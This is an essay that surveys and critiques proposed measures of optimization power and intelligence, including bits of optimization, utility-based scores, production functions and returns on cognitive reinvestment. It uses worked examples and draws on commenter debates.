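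Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, looked for a measure based on how fast expected utility rises. It was to be positive when expected utility was rising and negative when it was falling, and a constant positive score was to mean exponential growth. The formula that Altair tentatively suggested is a growth rate:

$$\text{OP} = \frac{\frac{d}{dt}E[u]}{|E[u]|}$$

Percentage growth in expected utility depends on where zero is set, though not on the unit. A rise from 10 to 11 is growth of 10%. Adding 90 to every utility changes nothing about the agent, but the same improvement is then a rise from 100 to 101, or 1%.

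*Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids this by measuring every utility from that of the worst outcome, $x_w$. It then asks what share of the expected utility under the baseline comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)\,\big(u(y) - u(x_w)\big)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,\big(u(y) - u(x_w)\big)}$$

In the eight-outcome problem, with utilities from 0 to 7, this gives X7 a score of 2 bits and X4 a score of 0.35 bits. Changing the unit or zero point of the utilities doesn't affect the scores.

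This formula is sensitive to the worst outcome, even one that could never happen. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus one million to the eight-outcome problem puts every real outcome about a million units above the worst. The differences among the real outcomes then barely affect the scores, which rise to 3 bits for X7 and 1 bit for X4, the same as under the original measure. The paper acknowledges this sensitivity as a flaw, but it says that a sufficiently terrible made-up outcome could push the score as low as one likes, when the effect is actually to turn the new measure back into the original one.

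The formula has a worse problem in the kind of case it was meant to handle. It was supposed to give the second best of three outcomes more credit when that outcome is nearly as good as the best. If the three are equally likely, the worst outcome always contributes zero to the sum, so the best and second best together make up all of it, and the second best scores 0 bits however close it is to the best. The best outcome scores about 1 bit when the utilities are 0, 99 and 100, but only 0.014 bits when they are 0, 1 and 100. In the second case, nearly all of the baseline's expected utility comes from the best outcome, so the agent gets almost no credit for achieving it, even though it is far better than the other two.

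### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) connects utility to bits through coding. An efficient code designed for a probability distribution $q$ describes a state of the world $x$ in $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits, so states that are likely under $q$ have short descriptions and unlikely ones have long descriptions. One could choose $q$ so that worlds containing a finished house have short descriptions and worlds containing piles of lumber have long ones. Building the house would then shorten the description of the world.

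Any utility function over finitely many outcomes gives rise to such a code. Set

$$q(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}$$

The description of $x$ is then $-u(x)$ bits long, plus a constant that is the same for every outcome. For four outcomes with utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0, the powers of two are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so the descriptions are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. Each additional unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit, so an agent that minimizes the expected description length also maximizes expected utility.

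Wentworth uses this to split an agent's behavior into two parts, making the world more predictable and making it resemble the model $q$. Commenters pointed out that Karl Friston's theory of active inference, in which agents act to reduce their own prediction errors, contains nearly the same idea.

As a measure of optimization, however, it again depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. Doubling the four utilities to 4, 2, 0 and 0 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but moving from the worst outcome to the best now saves 4 bits instead of 2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the extra bits are just extra units of expected utility.

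One commenter raised a different objection with Wentworth. Suppose the state of the world takes 100 bits to describe, and a person hates a quarter of all states, chosen at random, and likes the rest equally. Getting into a liked state narrows the possibilities by only 0.4 bits, however much the person cares about it. Wentworth replied that the number should be small, because a target that covers three quarters of the possibilities is easy to hit and seldom conflicts with what other agents want. He added that compression gives a meaningful sense in which a change is large or small, which utility alone doesn't. That seems right when states are simply acceptable or unacceptable. When some acceptable states are better than others, the code needs a unit of utility, and any positive unit works.

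### What a utility-based measure can look like

A theorem published in August 2023 narrows down what such a search can find. It concerns measures that take a baseline distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that an action leads to, and a utility function $u$, and it asks for six properties:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities lead to small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score alone.
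3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score alone.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its baseline level.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Choosing between two actions at random gives the corresponding average of their scores.

A seventh, informal wish was that the measure be interesting and not behave strangely. According to the theorem, a measure has the six formal properties only if it is expected utility, shifted so that the baseline scores zero and divided by some positive scale.

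The proof starts with the sixth property, which requires the score of an action to be an average of scores for the individual outcomes. The fifth property requires those outcome scores to rank all gambles in the same order as the agent's utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit. The outcome scores are therefore the agent's utilities on a new scale, and the fourth property fixes the zero point.

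The simplest example divides the gain in expected utility by the distance between the best and worst outcomes:

$$\text{OP} = \frac{E_{p_a}[u] - E_p[u]}{\max u - \min u}$$

In the eight-outcome problem, this gives X7 a score of 0.5, X4 a score of 0.07 and X0 a score of −0.5. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had suggested two similar measures, which could be useful but are not in bits. One measures the gain in standard deviations of utility under the baseline, and the other sets the highest attainable utility at 1.

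The theorem rules out a measure that has all six properties and ranks actions differently from expected utility. People have called this an impossibility result, which is a little strong, because the seventh wish is not a mathematical condition. Someone might still find a choice of scale that reveals something new.

Each proposal so far lacks at least one of the properties. In the table, Wentworth's measure is the number of bits an action saves compared with the baseline.

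| Measure | Ignores the unit of utility | Ignores the zero point of utility | Zero if expected utility is unchanged | Higher if expected utility is higher | Averages over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Share of baseline utility | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Altair's growth rate | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wentworth's bits saved | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
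| Garrabrant's least disturbance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Scott Garrabrant's suggestion, in the last row, is to give up averaging. An action gets credit for the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would have achieved an equally high expected utility, so any further disturbance counts as wasted motion. The formula is

$$\text{OP} = \min_{p'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') \quad \text{over all } p' \text{ with } E_{p'}[u] \geq E_{p_a}[u]$$

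where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes drawn from $p$ in a code designed for $p'$. (This covers actions that raise expected utility. For those that lower it, a second term measures the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline level.)

In this form, an agent that is certain to achieve X7 scores infinity, because a code designed for a world where only X7 occurs has no descriptions for the other seven outcomes. Swapping $p$ and $p'$ in the divergence lowers the score to 3 bits, which matches Yudkowsky's measure. An agent that is certain to achieve X6 would then score about 1 bit, compared with Yudkowsky's 2, because shifting probability towards all of the higher outcomes can produce the same expected utility of 6 with a smaller change to the distribution.

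### Scoring a sequence of states

The measures above score a single outcome or action, but many agents have to keep the world in a good state for some time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) shows that an ordering of states is not much help here, because ranks can't be added up. A sequence of states can only be judged by one position in it, such as its worst, best or median state. Suppose one agent produces X7, X0 and X7, and another produces X4 three times. The second agent does better if we compare their worst states, but the first does better if we compare their median or best states. The ordering doesn't determine which comparison to use.

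The post considers Altair's proposed solution, which replaces each state's rank with the number of bits needed to describe how far up the ordering the state is. Bits can be added, so with the scores from the eight-outcome problem, the first agent would total 6 bits and the second 3. However, the conversion requires a probability distribution over the states, which a deterministic setting doesn't supply.

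## What do bits of optimization leave out?

An agent that opens the six-digit lock scores 19.9 bits, whether it guesses the code on the first try or only after trying nearly all the others. Tim Tyler objected to this in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), an earlier and shorter account of the measure. He argued that if the score doesn't count tests, time or resources, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tests every possible outcome and keeps the best. He was right that nothing can beat it, since with a million equally likely outcomes and no ties, the highest possible score is 19.9 bits, and exhaustive search always gets it. Tyler added that the score seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem, so he wondered why anyone would call it "power" rather than, say, "factor".

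### Exhaustive search with a deadline

Tyler repeated the objection in 2012 in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*. Stuart Armstrong, who had written the post, replied that the measure is based on the outcome an agent actually achieves. If an AI will be smashed in a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search takes longer than that, it scores zero. Limits on time and memory therefore affect the score even though they don't appear in the formula.

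More time can greatly increase the bits of optimization an agent achieves. Suppose an agent tries the combinations of a six-digit lock in order from 000000, one per second. With ten minutes, it has a 0.06% chance of opening the lock and averages 0.01 bits. With a day, it averages 1.7 bits. With twelve days, it is certain to open the lock and achieve the full 19.9 bits.

Tyler replied that exhaustive search for ten minutes and exhaustive search for ten years then get different scores, so the measure isn't well defined until someone states the limits. Armstrong partly agreed. He applied the score to a whole system, meaning the agent with its code, hardware and available power, and accepted that the definition fails for an algorithm considered separately from any machine. Tyler largely conceded but noted that the score still covers only one problem at a time.

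Armstrong's reply saves the definition, but the score no longer rates algorithms, which is what someone choosing between two programs needs it to do. A program's score under one deadline is only one point on its score curve, and another program may do better under a different deadline. If the deadline is generous, both programs get the same score. Given twelve days, an agent that counts up from 000000 ties with one that works out the code in a minute.

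A system's boundary can also be hard to define. In 2008, a commenter imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, running the same software, where only one has enough energy nearby to get itself out. Counting the energy as part of the system gives two systems with different scores, while leaving it out gives one system with two scores. Yudkowsky had told the same commenter that he speaks of "optimization processes" rather than "optimizers" partly because of problems like this, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. That is reasonable, but the wider the system, the less we can learn from its score about any one program inside it.

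### Easy targets and hard ones

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a different problem in the 2008 discussion. A search is easy when a smooth slope leads to the best point, no matter how small the target or how large the space. But an agent may never hit a much larger target in a smaller space if nothing indicates where the target is, or if the slopes lead away from it.

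A faulty lock has the helpful kind of structure. Suppose each of its six dials clicks on reaching the right digit. An agent can then set the dials one by one, which takes an average of 5.5 settings per dial, or 33 in all. Opening this lock still scores 19.9 bits, because a random code is no more likely to work than before. Now take a silent lock with five dials and two working codes. Opening it scores only 15.6 bits, but it takes about 33,000 tries on average. So the first lock scores more and takes roughly a thousandth of the work. (A deceptive lock would click at wrong digits, and an agent that went by the clicks would never open it.)

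Phil Goetz, another commenter, suggested the problem of maximizing $y = -\lVert x \rVert$, where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the vector $x$. The answer is the zero vector. As with the wider printer, a larger range for $x$ or more dimensions gives that answer more bits of optimization without making the problem harder.

The most extreme case comes from a comment on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). The commenter, Toby, described two problems that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two of the $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so either one scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Many more strings qualify. If there were $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of them, all ranked equally, each would score 9,000,000 bits, about a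 million fewer than a solution to the first problem. Yet a few lines of code solve the first problem, whereas composing music is much harder. Toby also asked about a string that encodes the solution to a huge travelling-salesman problem. If exactly two strings of the same length were acceptable, it would score the same as the ten million zeros.

In the 2012 discussion, a commenter constructed two problems that are equally hard for a random guesser. In both, the agent receives $x$ and $z$ and has to find $y$. In the first, $x + y$ must equal $z$, so the agent only has to subtract. The second is the satisfiability problem, the NP-hard problem used as an example earlier: $x$ is a logical formula, $y$ assigns true or false to each of its variables, and $z$ is the truth value the formula should have. If the first problem uses 1,000-bit numbers and the second uses a formula with 1,000 variables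 and exactly one assignment that makes it true, a correct answer to either scores 1,000 bits. Subtracting takes roughly 1,000 elementary steps, whereas searching through the assignments could mean trying $2^{1000}$ of them. The commenter objected to a definition under which a desk-calculator program is as powerful as a machine that could solve every problem of the second kind.

### Difficulty one level up

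Yudkowsky responds to such cases by locating a problem's difficulty in finding a program that solves it. Toby's first problem looks easy because a person sees the short program immediately and doesn't notice the work of finding it. A mind that couldn't see the program might struggle to find each bit, and might find singing MP3s easy. If the agent could only submit random strings to a tester that returns yes or no, the first problem would be the harder one.

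A commenter objected that hiding the rule in this way changes the problem, and added that the first problem would again be much easier than the song if the tester gave a grade. This is correct if the grade is the number of neighbouring bits that match. A program can go along the string and test, for each pair, whether flipping the second bit and everything after it raises the count. This takes about 10 million tests, whereas random guessing with a yes-or-no tester would need around $2^{9{,}999{,}999}$.

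Yudkowsky's main example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers worked for a limited time and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, while Kasparov had to work at every game. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, which also had to search for good moves in every game, rather than with its programmers. The programmers should be compared with something like natural selection, which built Kasparov's brain. Deep Blue would play exactly as well if it had been written by a superhuman programmer, who might find the task trivial.

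*Measuring Optimization Power* uses checkers to challenge the view that a task with a known mechanical solution requires no optimization. Researchers had recently produced a program that plays provably correct checkers, so on that view, playing perfect checkers would require no optimization. Commenters agreed that this would be a strange conclusion, and one noted that somebody or something still has to produce the moves.

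This part of the reply is right that how well Deep Blue plays is a separate question from how hard it was to write, and that bits measure how well it plays. But it doesn't address Legg's complaint. Yudkowsky had offered bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, yet a very simple algorithm that nobody would call a powerful mind can get an enormous score on Goetz's problem with modest hardware.

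Legg thought that only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorems could deny this. Those theorems state that all search methods that never repeat a test do equally well when averaged over every assignment of values to outcomes. Few of these assignments have structure that a method can exploit. English (2000) shows in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* that almost all finite functions are so random that the shortest program for generating one is hardly shorter than a complete description of it. But the problems people want solved are seldom typical in this sense, so a method that exploits structure can have an advantage on them.

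Changing the baseline is one way to build Yudkowsky's reply into the measure. *A universal score for optimizers* (2018) describes a game in which an agent names a number from 1 to 10 and receives that many points. An agent that names 8 scores 1.7 bits for one round. If it names 8 again in a second round, it scores 2.7 bits for the two rounds together, and its score keeps growing with every round even though it has found nothing new. A commenter suggested a baseline of random programs instead of random moves. The program "always name 9" always beats the agent and has a fixed probability however long the game lasts, so the agent's score can never exceed a fixed limit.

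The same baseline deals with Toby's first problem. If a program that prints ten million zeros is 100 bits long, random bits will produce that program with probability $1/2^{100}$, so the zeros can score at most 100 bits. A song has no comparably short program, unless a short program can compose one, so it could now score far more than the zeros.

Judging a task's difficulty by how hard it is to find a program that solves it fails for satisfiability. "Try every assignment until one works" is a short program, and so is "start at 000000 and count upwards" for a lock. By this measure, a 1,000-variable formula is about as easy as subtraction, and a silent lock with a thousand dials is as easy as one that clicks. The measure leaves out the enormous amount of work needed to run the program once somebody has found it. The level-up account therefore needs to include running time. *Universal Psychometrics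 Tasks* (2015) does this by defining difficulty as the logarithm of the computational steps needed to find the best policy, including those spent trying and verifying other policies.

Even then, finding a program is itself a search, and how much work it takes depends on who is searching. Yudkowsky accepted that there is no absolute easiness, apart from the base case of random selection. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves downhill in small steps, while a human engineer calculates the slope's steepness and curvature and jumps. One commenter hoped to compare search spaces fairly by converting hard ones into easy ones. Legg answered that this is simple to do by listing all the outcomes from best to worst, but making the list requires having already solved the problem.

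So moving the difficulty up a level explains why a high score can be unimpressive, but the score still doesn't account for computation. When a commenter criticized the score in *A universal score for optimizers*, the author came to a similar view and wrote that a measure cannot capture how complex a game is while ignoring computation.

### What random search pays for a bit

For random selection, we can calculate exactly how the number of bits depends on the number of draws. Suppose an agent draws $N$ outcomes independently from the baseline and keeps the best. Each draw scores $-\log_2 U$ bits, where $U$ is the share of the baseline that is at least as good. If the outcomes are ranked finely enough that ties don't matter, $U$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

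It is easier to work with natural logarithms first. The probability that $-\ln U$ exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t}$, which is also the probability that a light bulb lasts longer than $t$ if it never ages and has an average life of 1. The best of $N$ draws corresponds to the last of $N$ such bulbs to burn out. On average, the first bulb fails after $1/N$, the next after another $1/(N-1)$, and so on, until the last one takes 1 more by itself. Adding up these waits and dividing by $\ln 2$ to convert to bits gives

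$$E[\text{OP}] = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right) = \frac{H_N}{\ln 2} \approx \log_2 N + 0.83$$

where $H_N$ is called the $N$-th harmonic number. The approximation is good for all but very small $N$.

| Random draws | Expected optimization power | Extra draws for about one more bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.8 bits | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 bits | 1,000,000 |
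| 1,000,000,000 | 30.7 bits | 1,000,000,000 |

Each further bit doubles the total number of tries for any finely ranked set of outcomes. The formula doesn't apply to the lock, because the lock has only two outcomes, open and closed. But a silent lock with twice as many codes, which is worth one more bit, also takes twice as many tries.

Wentworth applied this arithmetic to hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). Choosing the best of the world's roughly 10 billion people provides about 34 bits of selection, and requiring one-in-a-million ability in one skill uses 20 of them. If an employer also required a second skill that was equally rare and independent of the first, they would need a pool of about a trillion people. Wentworth notes that real skills tend to go together, so the pool could be smaller.

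An agent that can use structure needs far fewer tries. On the clicking lock, every extra dial adds 3.3 bits and takes another 5.5 settings, so the number of settings per bit stays the same however many dials there are. Opening a clicking lock with twelve dials counts as 39.9 bits and takes 66 settings on average. Opening a silent lock with twelve dials counts as the same number of bits but takes 500 billion tries. The bits therefore indicate roughly how many tries a blind searcher would have needed, on a logarithmic scale, but not how many the agent actually made.

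A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power from effort. Power is what the agent has achieved in the world, which other minds can observe without caring how it searched. Effort is roughly the number of search rounds times the resources each round uses, and it depends heavily on the method. Yudkowsky made the same distinction when a reader named David compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. David felt that the second program was more powerful, although the two score equally if their targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that David was trying to measure effort.

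Effort also needs careful counting. *Difficulty of the Difficulty*, a chapter of a textbook on optimization, counts the outcomes a program evaluates and distinguishes the budget for one run from the total over all runs. Someone who runs a program ten times and reports only the best result has used ten runs' worth of effort, even if the published figure counts only one run.

Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. Yudkowsky cares about optimization power because it determines how much an AI could help or harm humanity, and a program that wiped out humanity would be just as deadly if its search had been wasteful. Power alone isn't enough for choosing between programs or deciding how large a machine to buy.

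## Is intelligence optimization power divided by resources?

A measure that counts only results gives the same score to an agent that wastes its resources and one that uses them well. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed defining intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. He was answering a senior AI researcher who had suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that lines of code should be counted as spent rather than produced. An agent also spends memory and processing power, so if two systems get the same result, the one that needed the bigger computer should score lower.

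Yudkowsky's main example was evolution. Natural selection produced the butterfly, which no engineer can build, so its optimization power is enormous. But it found the design by testing variants in living organisms over billions of years, whereas an engineer can rule out a whole class of designs without building any of them. He concluded that evolution is stupid by human standards, despite its impressive products.

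Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimization*, the ability to reach highly ranked outcomes in many kinds of situation with few resources. He included "cross-domain" because being efficient at one task isn't enough. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but it couldn't have stopped him from kicking the computer off the table. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The definition can't require success in all situations, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no optimizer outperforms the others when averaged over all possible problems.

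The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, adopted the ratio as its working definition. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) starts from a definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then considers two agents that are equally good at this, although one needs far more resources. The frugal agent seems more intelligent, so the definition should take resources into account. MIRI admits that the ratio is vague and suggests a more precise version, which would measure optimization power over a standard set of goals and environments, with a penalty for resource use. (Ben Goertzel had already proposed a formal version.)

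The argument about the two agents correctly shows that when both have the same power, the one that uses fewer resources should rank higher. It doesn't show that we should divide power by resources, because subtracting a penalty for resources or dividing by their square root would give the same ranking. The choice of formula matters when one agent has more power and also uses more resources, which the argument doesn't cover.

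### Should efficiency count at all?

Some critics objected to including resources in the definition. One imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader and a phone that thinks like a second-grader with a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Another critic noted that a mouse can do far more than an ant but has a vastly larger brain, so the ant might have the higher ratio.

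Defenders of the ratio replied by imagining a lookup table that lists the right response to every possible situation. The table would solve problems as well as the agent whose responses it copied, but many people would hesitate to call it intelligent. The critic with the mouse answered that nobody could build such a table. Covering just one frame of video would take about $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ entries, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ particles. If a table did cure cancer and prove astonishing theorems, the critic would call it extremely intelligent.

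This is partly a dispute about the word "intelligence", and Yudkowsky's usage is compatible with both sides. He uses "optimization power" for an agent's impact and "intelligence" for how well it uses its resources. Having two numbers does no harm, provided that dividing optimization power by resources does measure how well the agent uses them.

### Twice the power for three times the resources

A critic asked what would happen if an AI's owner kept tripling its resources and each tripling doubled its optimization power. The ratio of power to resources would fall by a third each time. After ten triplings, the AI would have 1,024 times its original power but use 59,049 times the resources, so its ratio would be about 1/58 of the original. The AI might be able to take over the world by then, but by this measure it would be less intelligent than at any earlier point.

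One reply was that a competent agent should never be in this position, because with three times the resources it can at least do three times as much of what it was already doing. This is true of separate tasks, because scores for independent tasks add up. Three copies of an agent that each achieve 40 bits on a separate task achieve 120 bits in total. On a single task, extra resources may add much less. If an agent samples at random, tripling its draws raises its score from 40 bits to only about 41.6. The critic added that machine-learning methods typically show less than proportional returns, and that in many cases there are mathematical proofs that they can't do better.

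The ratio also depends on whether power is measured with a logarithm. A random draw would match a 40-bit result about once in a trillion tries, and an 80-bit result about once in a trillion trillion. If an agent goes from 40 bits to 80 by tripling its resources, its bits per operation fall by a third. But we could equally divide the expected number of random draws by the resources, and that ratio rises by a factor of about 370 billion. Both measures of power rank outcomes in the same order. Bits are better for an agent that works on many independent tasks, because the scores add up, but this advantage doesn't apply to a single task.

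The ratio gives its strangest results for agents that do almost nothing. In the eight-outcome problem, chance alone averages 1.1 bits, so an agent that performs no operations and leaves the outcome to chance has an infinite ratio. Random sampling averages 1.4 bits for a single draw but only 0.00002 bits per draw over a million draws, so an agent would get the highest ratio per draw by guessing once and stopping.

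### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources made little sense, and proposed using a *production function* instead. This is how economists relate what a system produces to everything that goes into it:

$$y = f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n;\; z_1, \dots, z_m)$$

Here $y$ is the output on some task, the $x$'s are inputs such as operations, memory and time, and the $z$'s are features of the system, such as the design of its program. A score curve is a slice through a production function along which one input varies and everything else is fixed.

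A production function also shows how much output would rise with slightly more of one input. This rate, a *partial derivative*, can be very different from the ratio of output to input. After a million random draws, one more adds about 0.0000014 bits, roughly a fourteenth of the average per draw so far. Someone deciding whether to make more draws needs the partial derivative, not the average.

Hanson acknowledged that someone still has to group different tasks and inputs sensibly and specify which features of the system count as its intelligence. He noted that this is hard even in studies of how human output varies with IQ.

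In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky replied that a partial derivative also divides an output by a resource, and asked whether it was really so much less naive. His objection holds for a single derivative, which describes an agent no better than a single average does. But Hanson was proposing the whole function, which gives the output and the slope at every level of resources.

Yudkowsky conceded the main objection with an example. Two minds have the same goals and work on the same kind of task. One achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations, and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios of bits to operations are equal, but he thought they might not be equally well designed, and that the 80-bit mind was probably the better one.

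A comparison with random sampling supports his guess. If each draw took one operation, random sampling would average about 41 bits with a trillion operations and 42 bits with two trillion. The 40-bit mind would be no better than random sampling, but matching the 80-bit mind by random sampling would take about 340 billion times as many operations as that mind used. Real draws take more than one operation, which increases both minds' advantage over random sampling by the same factor.

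He later called the division "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He was willing to accept a *partial ordering* instead, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds have no ranking. This fixed-budget comparison still puts evolution below human engineers. Yudkowsky argued that engineers with 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments would produce designs overwhelmingly better than biology's.

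That is plausible, but nobody has observed engineers with such a budget. A commenter noted that the example of the 40-bit and 80-bit minds likewise leaves out how each would do with the other's resources. More resources might not even help, since ten times as much memory might overwhelm a person. The commenter suggested that a measure of intelligence should include how well a mind copes with larger and smaller budgets. A score curve includes that information, unlike a ratio.

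### Four difficulties for the economist

Yudkowsky asked Hanson, or any other economist, to explain how production theory could better handle four difficulties. One is that pieces of information aren't interchangeable the way bushels of wheat are. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce an essay, the input and the output are both hard to quantify. Economists usually get around this by using market prices, but somebody has to set those prices, and Yudkowsky remarked that a society whose hedge funds are stupid will value things badly.

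He also wanted to recognize an agent's intelligence and goals by watching it, without assuming either. This is difficult because an agent that seems to be failing may just have a different goal, and agents with different goals have no common output to compare. An observer also can't assume that an agent divides its work into any particular set of tasks, or that it values its own memory and processing time correctly.

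Bits help with the third difficulty, since the improbability of a result has the same unit whatever the goal is. The other difficulties affect the ratio just as much. Calculating an agent's bits requires knowing its preference ordering, and dividing by "total resources" requires prices to combine operations, memory and time into one total. A production function doesn't need that total, because it takes each input separately. These difficulties therefore give no reason to prefer the ratio.

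It is also unclear which resources should count. If all of them count, adding hardware may not make an AI more intelligent, and bacteria might rank above humans, since they accomplish far less but also use far less. One commenter on a later paper suggested counting an agent's hardware as part of the agent and holding fixed only the actions available to it. On that view, someone who solves a puzzle by bribing the examiner is no more intelligent than someone who can't afford the bribe, but an AI does become more intelligent if a bigger computer lets it choose better actions. Another reader asked whether hands would then be a resource external to the brain, since losing them would make many problems harder to solve. The proposal also abandons Yudkowsky's original purpose, because it rates a wasteful search on a gigantic computer as highly as an efficient search that achieves the same result.

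### Two agents whose curves cross

Suppose a machine has 40 two-position switches, each with one right position, which makes about 1.1 trillion possible settings. Any setting with the first switch right beats any setting with it wrong, the second switch breaks ties, and so on. An agent can test a setting to see how good it is.

The guesser tests random settings and keeps the best one. The planner uses its first 1,000 tests to calibrate its instruments and learns nothing about the switches during that time. It then works through the switches in order, using ten tests to find the right position of each. If the budget runs out before it finishes, it sets the remaining switches at random. The table gives each agent's average optimization power, and that average divided by the number of tests used.

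| Tests allowed | Guesser | Planner | Guesser, bits per 1,000 tests | Planner, bits per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 bits | 1.4 bits | 75 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 bits | 1.4 bits | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,100 | 10.9 bits | 11.4 bits | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| 1,400 | 11.3 bits | 40 bits | 8.1 | 28.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 bits | 40 bits | 0.02 | 28.6 |

(In the last row, the planner stops after 1,400 tests because it has set every switch.)

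The guesser is ahead up to about 1,100 tests, and the planner after that. Neither agent is better at every budget, so Yudkowsky's partial ordering doesn't rank them until somebody states a budget. An owner who can run only 500 tests should choose the guesser.

Dividing by resources can change which agent ranks higher only when the agents have used different amounts, and then it can mislead. The guesser scores 75 bits per 1,000 tests with a budget of 100 tests, while the planner scores 28.6 with a budget of 1,400. But the planner has found the best of 1.1 trillion settings, and the guesser has found one that about 1 in 180 random draws would match.

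An agent that knows its budget in advance could guess when it has fewer than 1,100 tests and plan when it has more. It would never do worse than the guesser or the planner, and it would beat each of them at some budgets. This agent therefore ranks above both in the partial ordering, even though neither of those two ranks above the other.

### Balancing resources within one agent

Economics offers a way to compare the parts of a single agent. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improving systems will come to allocate their physical and computational resources according to a universal principle, the *resource balance principle*. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) states it in terms of an agent's subsystems. Giving a little more of a resource to any subsystem should raise expected utility by the same amount.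 If it would raise expected utility more in one subsystem than in the others, the agent can do better by moving resources there.

Suppose an agent divides 100 units of compute between vision and planning. With $x$ units for vision and $y$ for planning, its expected utility is

$$U = 6\sqrt{x} + 8\sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 100$$

An extra unit of compute is worth about $3/\sqrt{x}$ in vision and $4/\sqrt{y}$ in planning. With 50 units each, that comes to 0.42 for vision and 0.57 for planning, so the agent should move some compute to planning. With 36 units for vision and 64 for planning, an extra unit is worth 0.5 in either place, and no further move helps. Expected utility has risen from 99 to 100. (Where output rises in jumps, the two values may never be exactly equal, and the principle then requires only that no shift of resources would raise expected utility.)

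The agent can use expected utility as a common unit of value. If a new vision program would save ten units of compute, the agent can work out the expected utility of that saving and compare it with the expected utility of the resources needed to write the program.

This doesn't let us compare whole agents. Suppose a second agent's vision and planning both work half as well, so that $U = 3\sqrt{x} + 4\sqrt{y}$. Its best division of compute is also 36 and 64. Both agents are perfectly balanced, and an observer who saw only how they divide their compute couldn't tell them apart. Comparing their total utilities wouldn't help either, because each agent's unit of utility is arbitrary.

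Yudkowsky made a similar point about memory and processing power. If a mind values a unit of memory twice as much as a unit of processing power, memory may be twice as useful, or the mind may be bad at using its processor. An agent can use the principle to decide how to allocate its resources only if somebody already knows what each part of the agent can do with them.

### Spending on a better curve

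An agent can also use compute to find a better method, which, like sorting a list, saves compute later. Suppose an agent that completes 100 tasks a year devotes half of its first year's compute to research, and finds a method that halves the compute per task. It completes 50 tasks in the first year and 200 in the second. After one year, its output per unit of compute is lower than that of an otherwise identical agent that did no research, but after two years it is higher.

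The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how much further improvement an agent gets from using its improved abilities to improve itself again, which Yudkowsky calls the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. He starts from a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good that a machine better than any human at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Whether this would happen depends on those returns. Yudkowsky repeats his definition of intelligence but says it may not suit this question, because the narrowness of the target an agent can hit doesn't correspond closely to much that we can observe in history.

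He describes the returns with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. For an AI, $k$ would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If $k$ stays at 0.5, an initial improvement of 100 units leads to another 50, then 25, and the total never passes 200. If $k$ stays at 1.1, the tenth round after the initial improvement adds about 259 units, and the rounds keep getting larger as long as $k$ stays above 1.

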